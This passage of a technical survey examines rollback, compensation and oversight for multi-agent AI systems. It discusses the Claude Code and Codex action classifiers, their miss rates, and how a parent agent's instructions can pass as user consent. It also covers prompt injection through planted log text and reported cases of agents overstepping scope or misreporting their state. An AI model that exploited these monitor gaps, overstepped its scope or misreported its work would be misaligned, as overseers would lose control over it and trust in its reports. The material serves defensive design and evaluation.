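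In *SagaLLM*, Chang and Geng (2025) apply sagas to groups of agents. They prefer sagas to making every service wait for a common signal to commit, because this can block agents when the outcome is uncertain. They say a failed saga returns the system to its original state, which is slightly too strong for C because a reversed credit restores the balance but leaves two entries on the customer's statement.

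### Undoing 120 credits and 120 emails

C has finished 240 steps, two for each customer.

| Finished steps | Compensation | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| 120 credits of €20 | Reverse each credit | Two entries on each account, and a loss where the provider refuses |
| 120 emails | Send each customer a correction | Two emails, and perhaps an annoyed customer |

If the provider reverses every credit, the company recovers €2,400. If ten customers have already spent their credits and the provider refuses to reverse those, the company recovers €2,200.

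C credited each customer before emailing them, so a strict saga would send the correction first and reverse the credit second. If the reversal then failed, the correction would be wrong too. Reversing the credit first is better, because the email can then state what happened. The developer should order compensations by what each one depends on, and use reverse order when that is unclear.

C can't reverse the credits or send second emails itself, because its permission scope allows neither. The company could widen the scope in advance, but C could then do more harm if it misbehaved. A separate recovery program is safer. It would have permission to reverse only the credits logged for this job and to send one correction per customer, and that permission would still be valid after C's expires at the end of its hour.

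The company may also prefer to let the 120 customers keep their €20. They did nothing wrong, and the goodwill lost by taking the money back could be worth more than the €2,400 recovered. A runtime that reverses everything automatically removes that option, so a person should decide whether to take a compensating action for anything customers have already seen.

### When a compensation fails

A reversal is a request to an outside service, so it can fail like any other. If it times out, the recovery program should repeat it with the same idempotency key. If the provider refuses, the program should record the account and pass it to a person.

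If one customer's reversal fails, the runtime should usually continue with the other customers, because their reversals don't depend on the one that failed. B's compensations do depend on each other, so if the runtime can't point the service back to the old database, it must not delete the new one.

Unruh and colleagues argued in 2005 that groups of agents often can't restore full consistency and should aim for an acceptable state instead (cited in Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, 2026). For C, that might mean that no more credits go out, each of the 120 accounts has a known status, and somebody is responsible for the exceptions.

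### SagaLLM and STRATUS

Few researchers have built recovery for agents. *Always-On Agents* classifies 435 works and finds that 269 deal with retrieving stored state, while only 27 offer any rollback. It finds no work that reports how often recovery from faulty state succeeds or what resources it requires.

The figure of 27 is an estimate, because in a check two coders agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that at least one of them had labelled as rollback. It also combines work on restoring an agent's memory, compensating for a half-finished task, and reversing an outside effect such as a payment. According to the survey, the last of these is the rarest, and it is the one C needs.

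SagaLLM, Chang and Geng's system, is among the earlier attempts. Their main example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne:

1. A model proposes itineraries, and the user chooses one.
2. The system turns it into five bookings: the flight out, the Berlin hotel, the train, the Cologne hotel and the flight home. Each booking has a matching cancellation.
3. If a booking fails, the system cancels earlier ones and plans the affected part again.

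Under the basic saga rule, if the hotel in Cologne were full, the agent would cancel the train, the Berlin hotel and the flight out. SagaLLM also records which bookings depend on which, to identify the ones the failure affects. It stores each step's inputs, outputs and reasoning outside the model's context, because the model may fail to recall them by the time something has to be cancelled.

Separate validation agents, each with a context of under 1,000 tokens, check the plans. Chang and Geng justify this with a planning test about a family dinner. After the father's flight was delayed by three hours, Claude 3.7 produced a new plan that violated the prompt in four ways: it left the oven unattended, allowed 30 minutes for a one-hour drive, cut the time for side dishes and served dinner half an hour late.

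Chang and Geng's four problems all test planning. The results support using separate checkers, but they are weaker evidence that an agent can undo real actions, because getting a hotel to refund a booking is much harder than rearranging a dinner schedule.

Kang and colleagues tested a simplified version of SagaLLM's approach on customer-service tasks. Agents using it had a higher average score than unprotected agents in seven of 18 combinations of model and field, and a lower one in 11. The two models that did best without protection scored lower with it in all three fields. The score measures whether the agent completed the task, so it may not reflect some of the benefit of cleaning up after failures.

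STRATUS repairs faults in cloud systems. As Kang and colleagues describe it, STRATUS divides a repair into limited transactions and saves a checkpoint for each. An undo agent keeps the executed actions on a stack, so it can reverse the latest one first. To decide whether to keep a transaction, STRATUS uses a single number, μ, for how severe the system's problems are. The no-regression rule accepts a transaction only if it has not made matters worse:

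μ(after) ≤ μ(before)

This suits repairs on live systems, where an agent can't hold its changes back. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) likewise treats the rule as a form of rollback. However, the rule protects only what μ measures. If μ counted failed requests, B could lower it by restarting the billing service, but also delete a table that nobody had queried that day. The transaction would still pass, so the deletion would not be rolled back.

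### Robust Agent Compensation

Perera and colleagues' system, RAC, attaches to an existing agent and handles recovery in ordinary code where it can. It sits between the agent and its tools:

1. Before each tool call, RAC writes an entry marked "pending" to a log. Afterwards, it marks the call as completed or failed and stores any result.
2. If a call fails for a temporary reason, RAC waits and tries again.
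3. If that doesn't work, RAC asks a model for another tool that could do the same job.
4. If that fails too, RAC works backwards through the log and compensates for every completed call.
5. RAC adds a summary of what it did to the agent's context.

The last step lets the agent continue with correct information. For example, an agent that normally charges a fee for changing a booking can see that RAC has reversed the change and waive the fee.

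Perera and colleagues wrote three tests with failures that the prompt did not mention. In the first, a machine breaks down temporarily while the agent schedules jobs. In the second, the breakdown is permanent. In the third, the agent books flights for three people, but the third booking always fails, so the agent has to cancel the other two. The table shows how many of three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded.

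| Method | Temporary breakdown | Permanent breakdown | Group booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent with recovery instructions in its prompt | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| SagaLLM | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| RAC | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The group booking is closest to C's problem, and RAC failed it in one of three runs. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, every method failed all three runs. Perera and colleagues attribute the drop to hallucinations but say they need more results to draw firm conclusions.

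RAC also compensated more often than it had to. Perera and colleagues report 15 compensations for the group booking. Each run needs two cancellations, so even if 15 is the total for all three runs, it should be no more than six. RAC used 189,000 tokens on this test and SagaLLM used 95,000, but RAC took less than half as long.

The comparison with SagaLLM is also uncertain because Chang and Geng's published code did not run, so Perera and colleagues repaired it and tested their own version. That version sometimes got stuck replanning. In an extra run of the permanent breakdown without the usual limits, it went through ten rounds of planning, ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations and used five million tokens before it gave up.

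RAC did well on an existing benchmark of customer-service tasks. It completed 99% of the telecom support tasks, while SagaLLM completed 2% because it mostly handed the customer to a human. The benchmark counts a handover as a success, so their benchmark scores were almost equal.

### Who writes the compensation

In SagaLLM, a model writes the compensating actions when it turns the plan into code. RAC can get them from three sources. The agent's developer can list pairs of tools, such as "book flight" and "cancel flight". A tool's author can name its counterpart in the tool's MCP description. If neither has done so, RAC uses a model to find one. RAC also needs the inputs for the second tool, such as the booking reference, and uses a model to work them out if nobody has specified them.

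Perera and colleagues call RAC deterministic, but it is only partly deterministic when a model makes these choices. The model could pick the wrong tool, or call the right tool with another customer's credit number. In most of their tests, a model found the pairs. A version with hand-written pairs also succeeded in every run of the two breakdown tests. They report no result for that version on the group booking, where better pairs would probably help most.

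RAC also treats a tool as having no side effects if it can't find a compensating action for it. Perera and colleagues do this because many harmless tools, such as a command that prints text, have no opposite, and stopping for every one would make the agent unusable. But C's email tool has no opposite either, so RAC could reverse 120 credits, skip 120 emails and report a successful rollback. With the reversibility classes from Waghmare and Sufi's registry, the runtime could skip tools rated as harmless and send a person a list of the irreversible calls.

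A failed compensation can also prevent the rest from running. In the published algorithm, RAC stops at the first failure and returns the error to the user. If the 30th of C's reversals failed, RAC would not attempt the remaining 90.

SagaLLM checks that compensations have restored a consistent state, while RAC mainly relies on whether the compensating call returns an error. For credits, a developer should write the compensation before the job starts and test it on a dummy account by issuing a credit, reversing it, and reading the balance back from the provider. During a real recovery, the program should confirm that the credit number in the log belongs to the right account and that the amount is €20. Ordinary code can do this for 120 accounts in seconds.

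### Paying twice after a restore

Restoring an agent from a checkpoint can cause duplicate payments. Suppose C crashes after issuing its 120th credit, and the harness restores it to a checkpoint taken before the first. The checkpoint has no record of the credits, so C starts again at the top of the list.

Idempotency keys are supposed to make repeated requests harmless, but if C's model generates the keys, it will generate different ones the second time. The provider then treats all 120 requests as new and pays out another €2,400. Zheng and colleagues note that even at a model's most predictable setting, tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change its output.

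The test used Claude Code, running the open model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all ten runs that the tool restored after a transfer, and in none of the ten runs without a restore. The 100% rate comes from one model and a simple simulated bank, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice, but the comparison shows that the restore caused the second payment.

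A restored agent can also get back a single-use approval it has already used. In both trials, a service that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it again. A service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected it every time.

Zheng and colleagues also collected reports of repeated or leftover side effects in 12 frameworks.

| Framework | Issues found | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
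| LangGraph | 8 or more | Tools run again when the agent resumes |
| OpenClaw | 6 | Incoming notifications trigger work twice |
| CrewAI | 5 | The whole job runs twice and resends emails |
| Claude Code | 5 | A tool runs again after the user approves it |
| Google ADK | 4 | Rewinding leaves outside changes in place |
| Cursor | 4 | Undo also reverts other agents' work |
| AutoGen | 3 | The first step runs twice |
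| OpenAI Agents | 3 | Function calls repeat |
| n8n | 3 | Retries charge the customer again |
| LiveKit | 2 | Tools run twice |
| OpenHands | 1 | Commits repeat |
| Vercel AI | 1 | Tool calls repeat |

None of the 12 frameworks ensures that a tool call takes effect exactly once. A LangGraph maintainer confirmed the problem in that framework and said its architecture makes a fix hard. The problem counts come mostly from users' reports, so a popular framework may have a higher count without being less reliable. Some of the problems arise without a restore.

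ACRFence, the remedy Zheng and colleagues propose, keeps a log of irreversible calls outside the agent, where a restore can't erase it. After a restore, a small model compares each new call with the log. It ignores details that normally change, such as reference numbers and times, and checks those that express intent, such as the amount and the recipient.

- If the new call means the same as an old one, ACRFence returns the old response and does not run the call again.
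- If the call differs, for example because it pays someone else, ACRFence blocks it and shows the earlier record. The call can go ahead only as an explicit new branch of the work.
- If the call would reuse a spent approval, ACRFence tells the agent so before the agent tries it.

Zheng and colleagues have not yet built or tested ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the small model could misjudge a call. If the company owed a customer €20 for each of two separate faults, the second credit might look like a repeat of the first and never reach the customer.

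For a job like C's, the company can avoid that judgement by having the harness, rather than the model, build each idempotency key from the job's name and the account number, such as `billing-fault-1047`. A restored C would then send the same 120 keys, and the provider would ignore the repeats while it still has the keys stored. An ordinary mail server has no such check, so the email tool needs its own list of the customers it has emailed, and the harness must leave that list unchanged when it restores C.

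## Automated review when work is delegated and when it returns

Idempotency keys stop C from paying a customer twice, but they don't show whether the company wanted to pay that customer at all. Checking that requires comparing each action with what the user asked for. Coding agents used to leave this to the user, who approved or rejected each risky step before it ran. Increasingly, a second language model does the check and can block the first model's actions.

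### How delegation hides what the user agreed to

Suppose a manager types "move billing to the new database and credit the affected customers". The parent agent then starts subagent B with the instruction "migrate the database and delete the old one when you are done". A reviewer that reads the parent's conversation can see that the manager never mentioned deletion. Neither B nor a reviewer that reads only B's conversation can see this, because the parent's instruction appears there as the user's message.

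The best time to catch the added deletion is therefore before B starts, when a reviewer can still compare the parent's instruction with the manager's own words. That check can't detect a child that starts with a reasonable task and goes wrong later, for example after A reads instructions that a customer planted in the logs. Anthropic gives these two reasons for reviewing subagents when they start and when they return.

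### The three checks in Claude Code's auto mode

In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model (the classifier) approves or blocks actions in the user's place. The mode began as a research preview, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, and in August 2026 Anthropic made it the default on individual and team plans. Newer versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan. Unattended runs still start in manual mode, which denies any call that needs approval if nothing can approve it.

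Anthropic's documentation from autumn 2026 describes three checks on a subagent:

1. Before the subagent starts, the classifier reads its task description and can refuse to start it.
2. While it runs, Claude Code first applies the user's allow, ask and deny rules to each action. It then lets through most reads and most edits inside the working directory. The classifier judges nearly everything else, including shell commands and calls to outside services.
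3. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its work and final report before the parent reads the report. If the classifier objects, Claude Code puts a security warning at the top and delivers the report anyway.

The first check could stop B because the manager never asked for a deletion. If B started anyway, the classifier would still check the command that deletes the old database. By default, it blocks deleting stored data that the agent didn't create, unless the user named that data. But inside B, the parent's instruction names the old database, so the classifier may treat that as permission. B's edit to `billing.yaml` would skip the classifier if the file is in the working directory.

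Claude Code also suspends any standing permission to start subagents when a session enters auto mode, so that permission can't be used to bypass the first check. The classifier also reviews messages between agents, including instructions the parent sends after B has started.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations because an agent could use them to argue that the user had implicitly agreed. It removes the results so that text planted in a file can't influence the classifier directly. A separate probe scans those results and warns the agent about anything suspicious. When Anthropic gave the classifier both the explanations and the results, it became worse at catching overeager actions. A version given only tool calls missed the fewest overeager actions, but it blocked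 things users had plainly requested.

This design makes it hard to check where a value came from. When C credits account 1047, the classifier can't check whether A found that number in the logs. It might detect that A's report lists 3,000 accounts when the manager mentioned 300, but its rules cover dangerous actions rather than wrong answers. The parent therefore still needs a simple count of the accounts at the join point.

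### The March description and the current product

Anthropic's first engineering post on auto mode appeared in late March 2026. Some of the behaviour it describes has since changed.

| | First post, March 2026 | Documentation, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Check before the child starts | Can refuse the task | Can refuse the task |
| Check when the child returns | Reviews the child's full action history | Reviews its work and final report, but not for members of an agent team |
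| If the return check objects | Warns the parent | Warns the parent |
| Repeated blocks in an unattended run | End the process | Deny the action and let the run continue |

The check in the first row apparently reached users almost three months after the March post described it. It is the only check that compares the task with the user's request before the subagent starts. Anthropic's *v2.1.178* release notes, dated 15 June, describe it as new and state that a subagent could previously "request a blocked action without review". An older copy of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* documentation confirms that earlier versions checked the subagent's actions and its return but not its task. The March post may have described an internal version.

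The return check also handles failure differently from the check on each action. If the classifier gives no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies the action. If the classifier is unavailable for the return check, the parent still gets the report, with a note to verify the work before acting on it. This lets the job continue, but A's list could reach C if the parent passes it on without verifying it.

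### How often the classifier is wrong

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model looks at the same input again and reasons before it decides. Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error after the fast filter | Error after both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees | 8.5% blocked | 0.4% blocked |
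| 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The second stage cuts the number of ordinary actions blocked from 850 to 40, but lets through about five more of the 52 overeager ones. This may be reasonable for general coding, because 850 needless interruptions would lead people to turn the checks off. For C, which uses two tools and can do serious damage, the stricter filter would probably be better.

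In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly rated the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites history on a shared server. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. This weakness is troubling for delegated work because a parent agent's instruction can contain convincing evidence of consent that the user never gave.

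The 17% figure is also uncertain. It corresponds to about nine misses in 52 cases. With p = 9/52, n = 52 and z = 1.96, the usual 95% (Wilson) interval is:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

This interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The 0.4% rate of needless blocks is fairly precise by comparison, because it comes from 10,000 actions. The 9% to 30% interval accounts only for chance, not for how Anthropic found the cases. Anthropic collected them from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so overeager actions that nobody noticed are missing.

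### Five attempts at a 17% miss rate

A low miss rate for one action can become a high one over several. If each of five dangerous attempts has a 17% chance of getting through, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.83⁵ ≈ 0.61

At the two ends of the interval, 9% and 30%, the result is 38% and 83%.

The attempts are unlikely to be independent. If B tries to delete five old tables, the classifier will probably allow all five if it takes "clean up" as consent, and will probably block all five otherwise. If all five always pass or fail together, the chance that at least one gets through stays at 17%. For five children with unrelated tasks, it would be closer to 61%. Auto mode also returns to asking the user after three blocks in a row, and the chance for three independent attempts is 43%. That limit is less useful in an unattended run, which now continues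 after the block.

The same problem affects the two checks that can stop B's deletion. Once the first check has accepted the parent's instruction, the second treats it as the user's request and is more likely to make a mistake. The share of such cases that pass both checks is therefore probably well above the 3% or so expected if each check missed 17% independently. Anthropic has not published separate miss rates for the checks at the start and at the return.

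### People approve almost everything

Few users review carefully, so a careful human reviewer is a poor baseline for judging a 17% miss rate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Many also avoid the prompts. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks switched off.

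Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic's figures also show how far the two overlapped:

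| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding one of these testers as a second reviewer would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline is good evidence of approval fatigue.

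However, the testers were working in an artificial environment, where a mistake would not have damaged anything of theirs. People may read more closely before changing their own payment database. The study also doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked, which matters because a system that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how common such harm is overall. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different kinds of work.

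Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some rejections are probably just requests for a better design, but people seem to pay more attention to a plan than to each command in a long series. This is another reason for the manager to approve C's list and email text as a single batch.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also tested auto mode for Anthropic by inserting synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier after seeing some of the attacks, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across those attacks and a second set that Anthropic never saw. The attacks were designed to find failures, so 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work. Anthropic ran or commissioned every test in its August post, and none isolates subagents, so the 89% figure may not apply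 to a subagent whose instructions came from another model.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a second Codex agent that answers approval requests in place of the user. It reviews only actions that need approval, usually because they would leave the sandbox, so routine work inside the sandbox gets no review. According to OpenAI, user approval was still the default in May 2026.

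In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

The two companies' published results look similar at first:

| | Auto mode, March 2026 | Auto-review, April 2026 |
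|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked | 0.4% of 10,000 | 0.9% of the actions it reviewed |
| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
| Attacks missed | 5.7% of synthetic attempts to send data out | 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections |

These figures don't show which reviewer is better. Anthropic tested on real overeager actions, while OpenAI wrote or adapted its cases because dangerous actions are rare in its own traffic. OpenAI's 0.7% miss rate covers only three types of attack. Including destructive deletions and data tampering raises it to 9.8%, though Trębacz and colleagues consider many of those misses too minor to block. The 0.9% block rate comes from actions that users had approved, so some of those blocks may have been correct.

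These tests used GPT-5.4 as the reviewer. OpenAI (2026) announced in its release notes that it would remove this model from Codex on 31 August for users who sign in with ChatGPT, so the April results may not describe the reviewer those users have now.

Trajectory Labs compared both products for Anthropic in July 2026, running each of 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. In Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded under Auto-review and 19.03% with full access, so Auto-review seems to have prevented about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Auto mode had few such attacks to prevent, because only 0.09% succeeded against recent Claude models even without it. The results are therefore better evidence about the models than about the reviewers, and OpenAI has updated Auto-review since.

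Unlike Claude Code's classifier, OpenAI's reviewer can read tool results and the agent's visible messages, though not its hidden reasoning. This gives it more evidence about where C's account numbers came from, but also exposes it more to planted text. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the requests that trigger a review, and the list does not include a subagent's start or return, so a subagent that stays inside its sandbox can finish without any review. Codex stops the current turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews, whereas an unattended Claude Code run would continue.

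### Judgement and fixed limits

Both companies warn against relying on these reviewers alone. OpenAI says Auto-review is not a deterministic guarantee, and its testing found cases where the reviewer wrongly approved commands. Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. It also advises a deny rule for anything that needs a hard guarantee, since an instruction given in the conversation, such as "don't push", can drop out of the classifier's input when Claude Code shortens that conversation.

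A reviewer makes a harmful action less likely to go through, while a fixed limit reduces the damage it can do. Suppose C is led to order €60,000 in credits as one batch, and a reviewer misses such orders 17% of the time. The average loss is €10,200, but each time the company loses either nothing or the full €60,000. With a €6,000 cap and no reviewer, it loses at most €6,000 each time. With both, the average falls to €1,020 and the maximum stays at €6,000. If the company can have only one, the cap is the better choice.

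However, fixed rules can't express everything the company cares about. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security rules that developers write in Claude Code's instruction files with the controls built into the product. An automated count found a matching control for 16.6% of the rules, and human labels suggested the true share was lower. A permission pattern can block a command or a file, but it can't recognise a secret inside a file or decide whether a change fits the user's purpose. A fixed rule can't fully express "Credit only customers affected by the fault" either. For C, fixed limits should cap the amounts and recipients, and a reviewer can look for problems within those limits.

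### Warnings about effects that have already happened

The return check is most useful when the child's output has not yet affected anything. If planted text in the logs led A to add accounts to its list, a warning gives the parent a reason to discard the list before starting C. The parent is a model and may ignore the warning, so the company can use ordinary code to block C until a person clears any flagged report.

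For C itself, the same warning comes too late to stop the credits and emails, which C has already sent by the time it returns. The warning can only prompt someone to revoke C's access, work out which customers it contacted and begin compensation. Discarding C's report would make this harder, because the parent would lose a record of what C did.

If C's credits and emails are still in an outbox when C returns, the company can hold them there until the return check passes. The check can then prevent harm, provided the outbox blocks their release if the check gives a warning or no verdict.

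## What these structures cannot bound in the external world

An outbox that holds output until it passes review still releases any mistakes the reviewer misses. A better reviewer would catch some of those mistakes, but no reviewer can catch a mistake that isn't visible in anything it reads. Other harm begins only after release, when a customer or another company's agent reacts.

### Tasks that look the same to a check

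*Cordon* includes a general argument for why any check must miss some harmful effects. Let H be the full history of a task, including everything the agent reads, decides and does. A mechanism M has access to only part of that history, called its projection, π_M(H). Suppose that H leads to a forbidden effect, H′ leads to a permitted one, and

π_M(H) = π_M(H′)

M receives the same input in both cases, so it can't reliably release the harmless effect and block the harmful one. Randomizing the decision doesn't help. If M approves this input with probability q, it releases the harmful effect with probability q and blocks the harmless one with probability 1 − q, so the two error rates always add up to 1.

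The table applies the argument to the billing migration.

| Mechanism | What it has access to | Two cases it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
| Check on one tool call | The tool and its arguments | C credits an affected customer, or an unaffected one |
| Sandbox | The files and network addresses a command uses | B deletes temporary files from its workspace, or files it still needs there |
| Output filter | The outgoing text | A summary comes from a public notice, or the same words come from confidential logs |
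| Cordon | Recorded results, staged changes, pending effects and permissions | A customer still needs a credit, or support staff arranged one by phone |

A wider record can distinguish cases that look the same in a narrower one. In one of Cordon's tests, an agent ran a cleanup command that stayed inside its allowed workspace, so a sandbox would have allowed it. Cordon counted the staged deletions, found more than its policy allowed, and discarded them.

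Cordon records only what passes through its tools. Its commit rule refers to the user's current intent, but the runtime's only evidence of that intent is the user's words. Two managers could both type "credit the affected customers" when only one of them means to exclude customers who have already received a refund. The agent can't tell the two requests apart from its logs, but it can ask the manager, and the answer then becomes part of the record.

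The argument applies only to histories that are identical in everything the mechanism can access, and it gives no estimate of how common those are. It also concerns telling good effects from bad ones, which a cap such as C's €6,000 limit doesn't have to do.

### Permitted actions that combine into a forbidden effect

Suppose child A may read the payment records of 3,000 customers but can't send anything outside the company. Child C may email 300 customers but can't open payment records. A puts the records in its report, and C copies ten customers' details into each email. The 300 emails disclose the records of all 3,000 customers. Neither child has exceeded its permissions or its parent's, so the rule of attenuation holds.

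Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes checking each action against what the whole chain of agents has already done. Before the job starts, the company defines a scope

S = (R, T, D, X)

where R is the set of permitted resources, T the types of action, D the classes of data, and X the pairs of action types that must not occur together. At each delegation, software outside the model combines the parent's scope with the scope for the child's role:

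S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, T₁ ∩ T₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The child's permissions can only shrink, and its list of forbidden pairs can only grow. A gateway records the type of every action it admits. If X contains the pair "read payment records" and "send external email", the gateway blocks C's first email because A has already read the records.

Six budgets, including one for irreversible effects, also pass down the chain, and each child's usage starts at the amount its parent has already used. Muruaga proves that the resources an agent can reach within its budget never grow from parent to child. The proof covers only a single chain, so siblings that draw on the same budget still need a shared ledger.

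Muruaga also proves that the forbidden pairs work. Suppose an outcome requires two types of action, and X contains that pair. Whichever action comes second, the gateway has already recorded the other and refuses it, so the outcome can't happen. The proof has three conditions:

- X must contain at least one necessary pair for every forbidden outcome.
- The gateway must decide on one request at a time. If it checked A's read and C's email at the same moment, it could find neither in the history and admit both.
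- X must not change during the session.

Zhou and Zhang also point out that the result depends on adequate restrictions and on deciding one request at a time.

Leaving even one pair off the list can let attacks through. In 544 test cases where an attacker tried to steal data, every attack succeeded without protection and none succeeded with the full list. When Muruaga removed a single pair, 39.9% succeeded. Mislabelling tools can also let attacks through. On another benchmark, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks got through because the test's classifier had labelled two data-export tools as ordinary writes.

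The billing migration has a more basic problem, because it needs a pair of actions that looks dangerous: A has to read customer data and C has to email customers. Muruaga lets the company exempt a pair before the session starts if the declared task requires both actions, but the guarantee then doesn't cover that pair. A better option is to divide the action types more finely, for example into "read account number" and "read payment details", and forbid only the second alongside external email. This works if the company has a tool that returns only account numbers.

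The gateway's history also lasts only one session. In one of Muruaga's own attacks, the agent reads data in one session and sends it in another, and the gateway admits both actions. If the harness runs A and C in separate sessions, it has to carry the history from one to the other.

Muruaga tested the gateway without depending on the model's resistance to attack by inserting a malicious tool call into each run, just after the agent's first legitimate call. The tests covered 609 combinations of task and attack.

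| Type of attack | Succeeded without protection | Succeeded with the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% |
| Destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation, such as changing a scheduled payment | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Of the 18 attacks that still succeeded, 14 used the same type of action as the user's task. The gateway also lowered agents' task completion rate by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve sensitive actions, and by 13.9 points when nobody could.

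All the benchmarks were synthetic, and each malicious call came at a fixed point. An attacker who adapts to refusals might succeed more often. The method also does little about harm from a single permitted action. In 510 test cases of this broad kind, 60.4% of the attacks still succeeded. A €20 credit to the wrong customer would also get through, because it has the right type and amount.

### Data that a parent passes to its child

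In the example above, data moved from one child to another through a report. A parent can also pass data to a child in the instructions it writes. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) describes this problem for companies that share trade documents under contracts enforced by software. In its example, a shipping certificate contains public facts such as the country of origin, commercial quantities such as the weight, and identities such as the buyer's name. The main agent is allowed to read the public facts and the quantities, but its children can read only the public facts.

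The server refuses a child's request for the weight, but the parent can write the weight into the child's instructions, so the child never has to request it. Lee and Lee accept that their limit does not restrict what a child can learn from its parent. They have designed the limits on children but have not tested them.

Lee and Lee suggest two remedies. A gateway between agents could apply the child's limits to the parent's messages, or the runtime could track protected data as it passes through the parent's model. Their tests of a similar filter suggest that a message gateway would struggle. The filter removed protected fields from a tool's results before they reached the model. When the protected data was in labelled fields, it got through in none of 105 cases, compared with all 105 when the model only had instructions to protect it. They also tried values hidden in free text, in scans or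 in fragments, and the filter failed in all seven of those cases that their test could score. A parent's instructions to a child are free text, so a gateway would have to handle the harder kind of case.

Asking the parent not to repeat the data is unreliable too. In a separate study of 895 attempts to extract protected values, models leaked a value in 52 answers. In 27 of these, the model quoted the value while refusing the request.

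Lee and Lee worry most about an agent that helps write its own rules. They let agents draft rules but require a person to approve each one before it takes effect. Even then, a draft can widen access by changing a label instead of a rule. If children may read public facts and an agent relabels the buyer's name as a public fact, children can then read the name. Lee and Lee tried six such label changes and evaluated each over 344,512 possible requests. All six changed what agents could do, and a check that compared only the text of the rules flagged none of them. A person should therefore review label changes as carefully as permission changes before approving them.

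Keeping the data from the parent is the more dependable defence. If the payment service accepts an account number and looks up the card details itself, neither the parent nor C has them to pass on. Withdrawing access later is a much weaker defence. Zhou and Zhang note that an agent may still hold a saved result after it loses access to the source.

Children can also do harm by passing on false information. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) reports experiments in which agents on shared infrastructure had broader technical permissions than their assigned tasks covered. Agents overstepped only when the harness listed an out-of-scope option, and a competitive goal caused them to take it. Enforcing the assigned scope outside the model removed the harm from overstepping, but an agent could still misreport its own state while staying in scope. In the billing migration, B could report that the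 move had succeeded when it had failed, and C would then send 300 incorrect emails with full permission. The harness can prevent this by querying the new database itself before it starts C.

### Disclosure and other people's reactions

The company can't take back an email it has released, but it can sometimes make the disclosure harmless. If C emails a password to the wrong person, the company can change the password. But if C emails a customer's payment history, the company can't change that history or confirm that every recipient has deleted their copy.

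People's reactions are even harder to reverse. Suppose C's emails give 300 customers a wrong account number for future payments, and 60 of them update their bank instructions. The company can send a correction, but each of the 60 has to read it and change the instructions back. If 15 don't, 15 payments will go to the wrong account the next month, even though the company has fully repaired its own systems.

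Some customers may have agents that act on the email before anyone reads it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings in which agents interact. In the first, a single organisation governs every agent and can control the whole system. In the second, several organisations agree on shared rules, but none can directly control the others' agents. In the third, the open internet, there is no central authority. A, B and C belong to the first setting, but a customer's agent that answers C's email usually belongs to the third. Reid and colleagues warn that failures beyond the control of any single organisation can arise between such agents.

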